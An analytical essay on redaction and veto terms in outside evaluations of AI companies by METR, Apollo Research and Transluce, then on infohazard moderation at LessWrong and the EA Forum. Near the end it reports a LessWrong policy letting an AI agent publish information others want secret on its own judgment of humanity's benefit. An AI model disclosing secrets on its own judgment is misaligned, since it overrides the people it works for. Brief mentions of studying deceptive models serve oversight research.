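In the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the company wrote the first account of the evidence and METR commented on it. An assessor who investigates a company and writes the report has more control over what the report covers, but still needs the company's permission to investigate, and the company usually keeps the right to remove confidential facts. The agreements differ in whether the company can veto the report, what it can remove, whether the assessor may tell readers about the removals, and whether the company can delay publication.

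METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which OpenAI's staff had to approve, was an early case. OpenAI had supported this kind of pre-release testing by outsiders since GPT-4. In a comment on LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato later listed what METR had redacted: further details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had given OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. The list was three lines long and revealed nothing confidential, so METR could have included it in the report.

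### One public report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in what METR called a pilot. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). Each also supplied nonpublic information about what its models could do, how its staff used them and how fast the company was progressing.

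METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which nonpublic facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report that included the facts they had approved. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft as a courtesy. They could comment but had no right to approve the text, and METR made only minor edits to correct errors or add information.

The private reports let METR put its full case to each company before anyone discussed what to make public. The companies' approval of disclosures covered particular facts, not METR's opinions. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some evaluations for approval.

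A company could remove or anonymize any nonpublic information about itself, and METR told readers about a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that it hadn't noted the removal of some interesting supporting details. If there is no note, readers therefore can't tell whether a company removed nothing or removed something METR considered minor.

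METR also admitted to setting "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a weak claim is good practice, but the reluctance to contest redactions is more troubling, because the agreements let companies remove almost anything nonpublic and METR's objections were one of the few checks on this power. One reader commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments, by itself or others, to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

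### Leaving without anyone knowing

Any of the companies could also have left the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved nonpublic information for the report, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four that finished had started.

METR offered this option to build working relationships, since the process had no established template. A company is more willing to try something unfamiliar if it can leave without embarrassment. But companies with bad results have the most reason to leave. Suppose half of all companies would get a favorable private report, and 90% of those stay, compared with 50% of the rest. Then 64% of the companies in the public report would have favorable results, and readers would think the industry safer than it is.

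A company's right to leave silently can influence a report even if no company uses it. An assessor who knows that months of work could be lost if the company leaves has a reason to accept a redaction they would otherwise oppose. METR could reveal how many companies started and finished each round, but there are so few frontier developers that outsiders might guess which one had left. It would be better for the right to expire just before a company receives its private report. The company could still back out of an unfamiliar process silently, but it would have to decide before seeing its results.

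### Anthropic gives up its veto

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools.

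Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the outside assessors' conclusions but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for keeping some information private, as it did in its risk reports. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

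Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of the staged release of GPT-2 and now heads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, not just access. Redactions make tests harder to repeat, since another team can't rerun an analysis without the data. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

On October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own policy on risk assessments. In work under this policy, METR has had the right to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights, and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report learned only about removals that METR thought important. Under the newer policy, METR can also tell readers whether the company removed nothing or only minor details. METR still decides what counts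 as significant, and readers cannot check that decision.

The older terms still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on October 20 and which covers another part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before the new arrangement, so it could veto the review or redact any part of it, and they had seen only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to its comments, mostly to wording, and did not change any conclusions. They expected different terms in future. Reviewers who know that a company can stop their review may choose safer criticisms from the start, even if the company never uses its veto, but nothing in Jurkovic and colleagues' account suggests that this happened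 here.

Assessors also have to protect the confidential information that companies give them. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". Only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. METR also gives its staff standard replies to sensitive questions, much as a reader of Conjecture's policy had suggested. These precautions make leaks less likely, but they also prevent most of METR's staff from checking the evidence behind its most sensitive findings.

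### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had answered Amodei's pledge with a similar one on September 12. Ten days later, the company published seven principles for outside assessors, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

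Delaying publication makes sense for a weakness that OpenAI can fix, as it does for a software bug. It makes less sense for a finding that has no fix, such as an estimate of how fast AI is improving, because the delay then mostly gives the company time to prepare its reply.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one such assessment. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks from early December examining how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent. It covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI's reviewers receive the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce can say publicly if these redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

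Transluce may examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it may not publish any results about such models. This restricts Transluce much more than redaction would, because if the unreleased model behaved far worse than the public ones, the report could not say so even in general terms. Outside the project, only the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would learn of the finding, because it receives the complete results. Transluce can also appeal to the committee in disputes about redactions or access. The committee can act on what it reads, but it belongs to the organization that Transluce is assessing.

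Transluce's terms on access are also worth copying. Transluce may ask for more access as the work goes on, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A company can keep something from being published by refusing to show it to the assessor, which leaves nothing to redact. An assessor who may disclose redactions but not refusals couldn't tell readers that this had happened.

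Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has sent six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

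Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule prevents an engineer's guess from appearing in print as a fact about the company. It also gives OpenAI a second chance to withhold something an employee has already revealed. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which makes refusing less attractive.

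The table compares five of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the company can block | What it can remove | What readers learn about removals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Nothing in the public report except its own nonpublic information | Any nonpublic information about itself | Only those that METR thinks highly relevant | A week's notice, with no right to postpone |
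| METR's review of October 20, 2026 | The whole review | Any part | That Anthropic removed nothing | Possible by threatening a veto |
| METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 | Not METR's conclusions | Any nonpublic information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | No such right in the redaction statement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unconfirmed information from employees | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavorable | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | OpenAI can ask |
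| Transluce at OpenAI | Results about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions | OpenAI can ask |

The other two agreements are harder to compare. METR planned to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and had a preliminary agreement for a second assessment. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some findings as it goes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this resembled contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

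Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Transluce says it does not have this. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of the promise (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz agreed, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in. The complaint about access is fair, but OpenAI's disclosure terms compare well with Anthropic's. Apollo's agreement rules out one bad reason for a redaction that METR's redaction statements for its work at Anthropic do not mention.

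### METR's assessment of November 5

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has been the hardest test of these rules so far. It tried to measure, from inside the company, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. AI companies increasingly use their own models to help build the next ones, and if this makes progress much faster, the public and governments have less time to prepare.

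According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work lasted eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

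Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks with results that are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

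The main public evidence is an index combining scores from many benchmarks, which Anthropic adapted from one that Epoch AI designed. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, possibly because the earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

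Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe. These appear below, beside the related information that became public.

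| Subject | What readers can learn | What Anthropic kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance | How fast benchmark scores rose, including those of unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes of the speedup | METR's guess of 80% for AI, and its confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Estimates of progress in algorithms |
| What might slow progress | METR's general conclusions | Details of the bottlenecks |
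| Future models | That Anthropic showed METR forecasts of a future model's results | Details of the forecasts |

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR published this figure, which it regarded as very loose evidence, but could not publish stronger evidence, the estimates of progress in algorithms. This is a predictable result of the company's reason for redacting, because a rival could learn most from the measurements that best explain the company's progress and little from an informal poll.

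METR was also able to publish a conclusion awkward for Anthropic. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, as Brinsa recounts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

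As part of the investigation, Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusions that could be redacted. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know that the check was not completed.

### What readers can infer from the redaction statement

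METR opened the assessment with a redaction statement. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. It also wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions and had described every redaction important to those conclusions, either in its table or at the relevant place in the text. Some of the removed material was hard to describe clearly without revealing it.

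Readers can therefore rule out a hidden fact that METR considered important but did not mention at all. They also know that METR did not derive its answer from the benchmark scores alone. "A majority" could mean 51% of the best evidence or 95%, and another evaluator might disagree with METR about which evidence was best.

When assessors are free to state their conclusion, it is also harder for a company to mislead readers by removing only the evidence it dislikes. Suppose METR had ten equally good measurements, five suggesting a speedup of 1.5 and five suggesting 2.5, and the company removed the higher ones. The published measurements would suggest 1.5, but METR would still report about 2, so an attentive reader would realize that the missing evidence pointed higher.

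In this case the published benchmark analysis gives 1.9 and METR's overall estimate is about 2, so the two nearly match. The redacted evidence may have agreed with the benchmarks, or some of it may have pointed higher and some lower. The second possibility has some support, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the hidden case was stronger than the public one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That reading goes a little too far, because the redacted evidence could be more informative without pointing to a higher number.

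Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. As Brinsa pointed out, METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and thought readers had to rely on METR's judgment much more than was ideal.

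Anthropic's reason for removing the details is respectable. They are capability insights, and anyone who worries about the pace of AI should want fewer rivals to have them. But the same reason would justify removing almost any useful measurement of AI progress, and it coincides exactly with Anthropic's commercial interest. The published conclusion may also speed up rivals somewhat by showing them that using AI for research is worthwhile. Anthropic accepted that risk, which suggests it sees some value in public knowledge. It might have accepted somewhat more risk, for example by letting METR give wide ranges for some of the missing figures.

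People with legal authority could read the redacted material. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if there could be no report without them, but he wanted Congress to see the full version and supported a proposal to subpoena the company. Congress could then judge whether METR had described the redacted evidence fairly, and Anthropic's rivals would not learn that evidence unless someone in Congress leaked it.

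### The dispute about METR's independence

Readers who can't see the evidence have to decide whether to trust the assessors who saw it. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that readers should not rely on METR in that role. Gyges was responding to Amodei's pledge, before METR had published the terms of its access or its November findings.

Several of the objections concern personal and financial ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Its recent funding included $10 million from a program at RAND. Gyges traced that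 program's money to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspected that the money had always been intended for METR but could not prove it.

The other objections are about capacity and power. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. A bank can't turn away its government supervisor, but METR has only the access Anthropic chooses to give it.

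METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. It says that donations fund it and that it uses the free access for evaluations, research and engineering. It also says that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports any that remain. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

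METR's record suggests that it is willing to publish findings Anthropic dislikes. It found a misreported survey answer in one risk report and, in November, questioned whether the company had missed its own warning threshold. But the public record can't show which criticisms METR left out, and METR has admitted leaving some out of the Frontier Risk Report. METR's capacity of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, is enough to give a useful answer to one question. It is far too little for what Amodei had promised, which included checking that the company follows its safety practices and reporting incidents.

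The objection about power is the most persuasive, because METR partly concedes it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Moving out of the shared office or paying for its own use of the models would not remove that risk. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, and thought Anthropic could at least have given a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight. A contract guaranteeing METR's access for several years, whatever it publishes, would be a modest version of the second idea. It would also give METR less reason to set such a high bar for contesting redactions.

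## How LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum moderate hazardous posts

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum host much of the public debate among people who worry about AI catastrophe. Established users can publish there without approval, and moderators usually see a post when everyone else does. Companies, by contrast, redact an assessor's report before outsiders read it. Private review before posting is available on both forums but optional.

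By the time a moderator reacts, people may have read the post, quoted it or saved a copy. Removing it can reduce the number of future readers, but it may also attract more. This is called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Suppose 500 people have read a post when a moderator deletes it, and 2,000 more would have read it over the next year. If ten of the first 500 complain publicly, and each complaint sends 300 curious people to a saved copy, the post ends up with 1,000 more readers than if the moderator had left it alone. The new readers also know that somebody considers the material dangerous.

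Short of deleting a post, moderators can move it back to the author's drafts, hide it from the site's listings, cut one passage or not promote it. The EA Forum may also encode some personal information instead of removing it. One method is rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that an ordinary search for a name doesn't find it. In a discussion of the EA Forum's *An update to our policies on revealing personal information*, one participant expected that search engines, with the help of AI, would be able to decode rot13 before they could click a button that reveals hidden text. Neither method would protect a dangerous recipe, because anyone who wanted it could decode or reveal it in seconds.

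### Roko's basilisk

The best-known post removed from either site was published on LessWrong in July 2010. In it, a user called Roko argued that a powerful future AI might punish people who had imagined it but had not helped to create it. Most commenters rejected the argument, mainly because an AI that already existed would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded LessWrong the year before, replied with a furious comment, partly in capital letters, calling Roko an idiot. The Alignment Forum's wiki article *Roko's basilisk* reproduces the comment. Yudkowsky said he was banning the post because it might give people "horrible nightmares" and because thinking about such threats in enough detail might give a future AI a motive to carry them out. Roko had reported that one person at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) was already having terrible nightmares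 about the idea. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone, perhaps including himself, knew enough for the second danger to be real.

Yudkowsky then deleted the post and all its comments, and banned further discussion of the subject on LessWrong. The ban lasted several years and had ended by late 2015.

He later explained more fully on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct, but had worried that somebody might repair it. He thought nobody could benefit from knowing such an idea, so even a small chance of harm justified deleting it, and he considered this the obvious general procedure for possible infohazards. He also said that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko and had failed to make clear that yelling did not mean he agreed with the argument.

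Yudkowsky's reasoning is valid if deletion does no harm, but here it did considerable harm. A few months later, an anonymous editor added the story to an article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a site critical of the forum. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that LessWrong users believed the argument. The coverage grew into a separate article, whose editors thought Roko had meant to promote Yudkowsky's plans for AI, when he had been criticizing them. LessWrong users could not correct any of this on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the incident for years.

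In 2014 the web comic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate published an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. LessWrong users in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* expected curious visitors. One suggested a page explaining what they actually thought of the idea, since RationalWiki's article topped Google's results. The basilisk later reached people with no interest in AI safety. According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, Musk thought of a pun on its name and found that the musician Grimes had already used it in a 2015 video. The ban is still part of the idea's appeal, and IFLScience's *Roko’s Basilisk* mentions it before explaining the argument.

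The ban's effect on the basilisk's fame is uncertain, because the idea is frightening, easy to retell and memorably named, and might have spread anyway. According to the Alignment Forum, this was one unusual incident and may not support any strong conclusion. There is better evidence that the ban misled people about LessWrong. Several publications reported that its users took the basilisk seriously, but none offered evidence beyond the moderation itself. The writer Gwern, a longtime user, thought that only a few people took it seriously.

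Yudkowsky might have avoided much of this by deleting the post without comment and writing to Roko privately. Instead, he said publicly that the post contained something dangerous, and his ban on discussing it then prevented anyone from explaining why it probably didn't. He had a strong reason not to draw attention to the post if he thought a working version of the argument was a serious possibility. If he thought that very unlikely, a public rebuttal would have been safer than years of silence.

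### The 2012 deletion policy

Two years after the deletion, Yudkowsky wrote down the rules he had been following informally and announced them in *Meta deletion policy* (2012). He expected he would soon have to delete the announcement.

The policy covered information hazards as well as common problems such as spam and harassment. It also let moderators delete posts about any topic, other than rationality, that they had asked people to stop discussing. Users objected that this clause made the rest of the list more or less redundant, because moderators could use it to remove anything. One pointed out that the section on information hazards explicitly excluded mental health reasons, so it did not seem to cover the basilisk. Another replied that the open-ended clause did cover it, and did not much mind, because a rule that amounts to "because Eliezer says so" is at least clear.

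Moderators need some discretion, because nobody can list every hazard in advance and a detailed list would itself be an attention hazard. In *New censorship against hypothetical violence*, a related thread about a proposed ban, one user supported only censorship based on a person's judgment, because simple rules miss too much. Another agreed that moderators need discretion but also wanted a list of rules they could point to, so that people whose posts were removed would be less likely to feel singled out.

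The 2012 clause required moderators to ask people to stop before deleting anything under it. This gives users fair warning, but a public request to stop discussing a hazardous topic reveals the topic to everyone who reads the request, as Yudkowsky's comment to Roko did. A private message would warn users without publicizing the topic, but it would reach only people who had already raised it.

Users also suggested returning deleted text to its author. One considered it a breach of etiquette to destroy something a person had put effort into writing. A moderator of a large section of Reddit had returned deleted posts for a long time but eventually found it too much work. Others thought LessWrong could automate the process. LessWrong's current team lets authors keep access to anything it takes down. This makes a mistaken removal much easier to reverse, and adds little risk because the author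 already knows what the post says.

The owner of an email discussion list objected to the whole approach. The list had no written moderation policy, and its owner blocked only spam and the occasional completely off-topic post. Nothing particularly bad had happened in the list's first decade or so. Another user replied that a private list is very different from a more accessible forum that displays organizations' logos. The list's record is also weak evidence about infohazards, since it may never have received one.

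The policy illustrated the danger of repeating hazardous material with a 1997 episode of the cartoon Pokémon, which contained flashing lights that could cause seizures. It said that most of the 685 children who went to the hospital had seen the flashes in news reports about the episode, not in the episode itself. A user checked and found that 618 children had gone to the hospital before the evening's news reports replayed the sequence. Some children did fall ill after the replays, though nobody knows how many, so the danger of repetition was real but much smaller than the policy claimed. Yudkowsky promised to try to correct the text. Readers found the mistake only because they could see and discuss the example.

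### Pathogen designs and criticism of the CDC

In 2020 a user asked LessWrong to delete a post criticizing how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had responded to the coronavirus. Ben Pace, one of the site's administrators, wrote a reply and also published it as a separate post, *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*. *Thoughts on the Scope* seems to be the fullest public account of how LessWrong would treat a hazardous post.

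Pace believed that people working on catastrophic biological risks agreed on suppressing two kinds of information: designs, even rough ones, for pathogens that could kill millions, and system weaknesses that adversaries could exploit now. He gave no current examples because he thought they could be very damaging, and referred readers to an old one that no longer applied.

If someone posted their best guess at how to build a pathogen that could kill 1% or more of the world's population, Pace would proceed as follows.

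1. Move the post back to the author's drafts, as a preliminary measure.
2. Talk to the author and encourage them to think carefully about the danger.
3. Put the author in touch with people who have thought about such problems.
4. Remove the post from LessWrong if the author seems actively indifferent to the harm it might do.

Pace would first hide the post, which stops new people from reading it and is easy to undo, and then argue in private. This is nearly the reverse of what happened in 2010. He accepted that he couldn't stop the author from publishing elsewhere, but LessWrong's pages rank highly in search results, and he did not want a pathogen design to be that easy to find.

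The last step wrongly depends on the author's attitude, since a design for a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its author is indifferent or deeply concerned. Pace could imagine an author having reasonable disagreements with him, but he did not say what he would do if a thoughtful author listened to everyone and still wanted to publish. A post containing material this dangerous should stay in drafts until the people consulted agree that it is safe.

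Pace refused to remove the criticism of the CDC. He and his housemates were trying to work out whether they could safely go to the grocery store, and it helped to know when to trust official advice and when to check it. He also thought institutions change most readily during a crisis, so people should point out the CDC's failings immediately instead of leaving them to historians. And he was suspicious of any request to protect a powerful organization from honest criticism.

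Pace took the opposing argument to be that the post might go viral and convince Americans that the CDC was incompetent. If the CDC later recommended a mass quarantine, people might then ignore it and die. Pace agreed that this would be severe but said it would not be an existential catastrophe, the kind of case in which he thought Bostrom's argument for secrecy applied. He compared the post to early work by GiveWell, which evaluates charities. GiveWell's criticism may have cost some lifesaving charities money, but Pace thought it saved far more lives by directing donors to better ones.

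An existential catastrophe is too high a bar for removal, and Pace did not apply it consistently. His list included the design of a pathogen that could kill several million people, which would not end humanity. He first wrote that he could imagine taking down advice on how to escape a quarantine, but later added that this example was less clear than he had thought, because people often give such advice partly out of distrust of their government. He said he no longer had a rule he was confident in. A better distinction is between instructions and criticism, because replies can help readers judge criticism but can't make a working pathogen design less useful to someone who wants to build it.

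A critic who had replied to the original post said that Pace had answered the wrong argument. The critic had objected that the post was full of factual errors and unreasonable complaints, and that it told people who knew nothing about the disease that they would be better off ignoring the CDC in future. This was a request for higher standards and had nothing to do with existential risk. Another reader had taken the original complaint to mean that the post was true but should not have been published. The confusion is partly over the word "infohazard". Pace used it for any damaging information, including an argument with a false conclusion, whereas Bostrom's definition covers only true information. Moderators can ask for a correction when a post is false, but correcting a true and dangerous post would only make it more useful to people who might misuse it.

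Pace's two categories also leave out capability insights, the material that Conjecture and MIRI worried about most. His statement has no rule, for example, for a post that explains how to train a model more cheaply. He did say that LessWrong's engineers had thought about ways to publish sensitive AI work in stages, and that he had spent a long time considering how the site could support private vetting.

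### The Effective Altruism Forum's rule

The EA Forum's written rule is very short. Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum* includes "Information hazards that concern us" in a list of things that moderators discourage and may delete or edit out. The guide does not define the term or say which hazards concern the moderators. It is much more specific about misleading titles, warning against capital letters, unnecessary numbers and promises of "an amazing opportunity". As with LessWrong's 2012 clause, an author can't tell in advance whether a post would break the rule.

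The EA Forum's procedure is clearer. Moderators tell authors when they remove something, and are willing to discuss how it broke the rules and whether a revised version would be acceptable. Anyone can appeal a decision, including one about another person's post, and can do so anonymously. In September 2026 the guide still said that moderators were working on a formal process to have someone outside their team review every appeal (Lizka).

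Outside review matters here because moderators may remove more safe posts than dangerous ones even if they rarely make mistakes. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts a year, of which five are hazardous. Moderators who catch four of the five, and wrongly remove one in every thousand of the others, will take down four hazardous posts and about ten harmless ones. Appeals let them restore some of the ten. But someone who wrote a hazardous post can also appeal, so the reviewer has to be someone the moderators trust with the text.

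Moderators depend on users to report problems. They don't read everything, and they say they probably won't remove personal details unless somebody asks them to (EA Forum). Users can report a post through a menu that sends the moderators a note, and the guide encourages them to report even when unsure. Reporting a hazard this way is much safer than commenting publicly that a post is dangerous.

### LessWrong's current approach

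LessWrong's tag page for information hazards says the tag is for discussing the subject, "Not for actual Information Hazards themselves". It also warns that excessive control of information has dangers. Otherwise the site's moderators rely heavily on judgment.

In May 2026 Mikhail Samin argued in *There should be a discussion about LW’s policy to allow calls for violence* that LessWrong should ban specific calls for violence, as most large platforms do. Oliver Habryka, the head of moderation, replied that he would very likely remove a comment inviting readers to help firebomb a named company's office, and would report it to the police. He would allow general advocacy of violence, because he wanted people to see how strongly other users opposed it. He expected to decide most cases individually and build up precedents.

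jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, was not worried that such posts would persuade anyone, since other users were eager to argue against them. The developer's concern was that visible censorship would make outsiders think LessWrong users secretly sympathized with violence. Outsiders had drawn a similar conclusion from the basilisk ban, and another participant in the thread remarked, "We know what happened the last time someone deleted a comment on LessWrong."

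This argument for leaving bad posts up only works if replies can undo the harm, so it doesn't extend to dangerous technical details. Samin suggested a compromise in which moderators would remove a call for violence from the discussion but keep it in the moderation log, possibly visible only to established users. That might work for threats, but it would be a mistake for infohazards, because the log would gather the most dangerous things anyone had posted in one easy-to-find place.

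LessWrong's rules also encourage some disclosures by AI agents. As of April 2025, its policy on machine-written text normally requires a human author. But an AI agent may post information that is not widely known, even if someone would prefer it kept secret, provided the agent has thought the matter through and believes that publishing would substantially improve humanity's prospects (LessWrong). An agent that is unsure should contact a moderator first.

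If many AI agents held the same information, this exception would risk the unilateralist's curse. Under the policy, the exception is more likely to apply to an AI that is the only copy of itself, which reduces the problem. Requiring every agent to ask a moderator would be safer still, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't think it needs to ask.

### How often moderators remove hazardous posts

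Nobody outside the two moderation teams seems to know how often they use these powers. The basilisk seems to be the only well-documented removal of a post as an infohazard on either site, and neither site seems to have published a count. Many posts in LessWrong's *LW Moderation* collection concern banned users, abuse of the voting system and standards of argument. Moderators may remove hazardous posts very rarely, or they may do it without attracting notice. It is also unknown how often they have removed safe posts or missed dangerous ones.

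The public record of moderation may be shrinking. One EA Forum user who received a private warning about voting recalled that moderators used to give such warnings in public comments, and preferred that practice because other people could discuss whether a warning was fair. Private contact is clearly better for a hazardous post, but it leaves outsiders no record to check.

Without describing any post, both sites could publish how many posts they removed or returned to drafts as infohazards, how many came back after revision, and how many authors appealed and won. If a site announced one removal the day after it happened, a reader could find the missing post by comparing saved copies of the front page. A total covering two or three years, published some months after the period ended, would make that search much harder.
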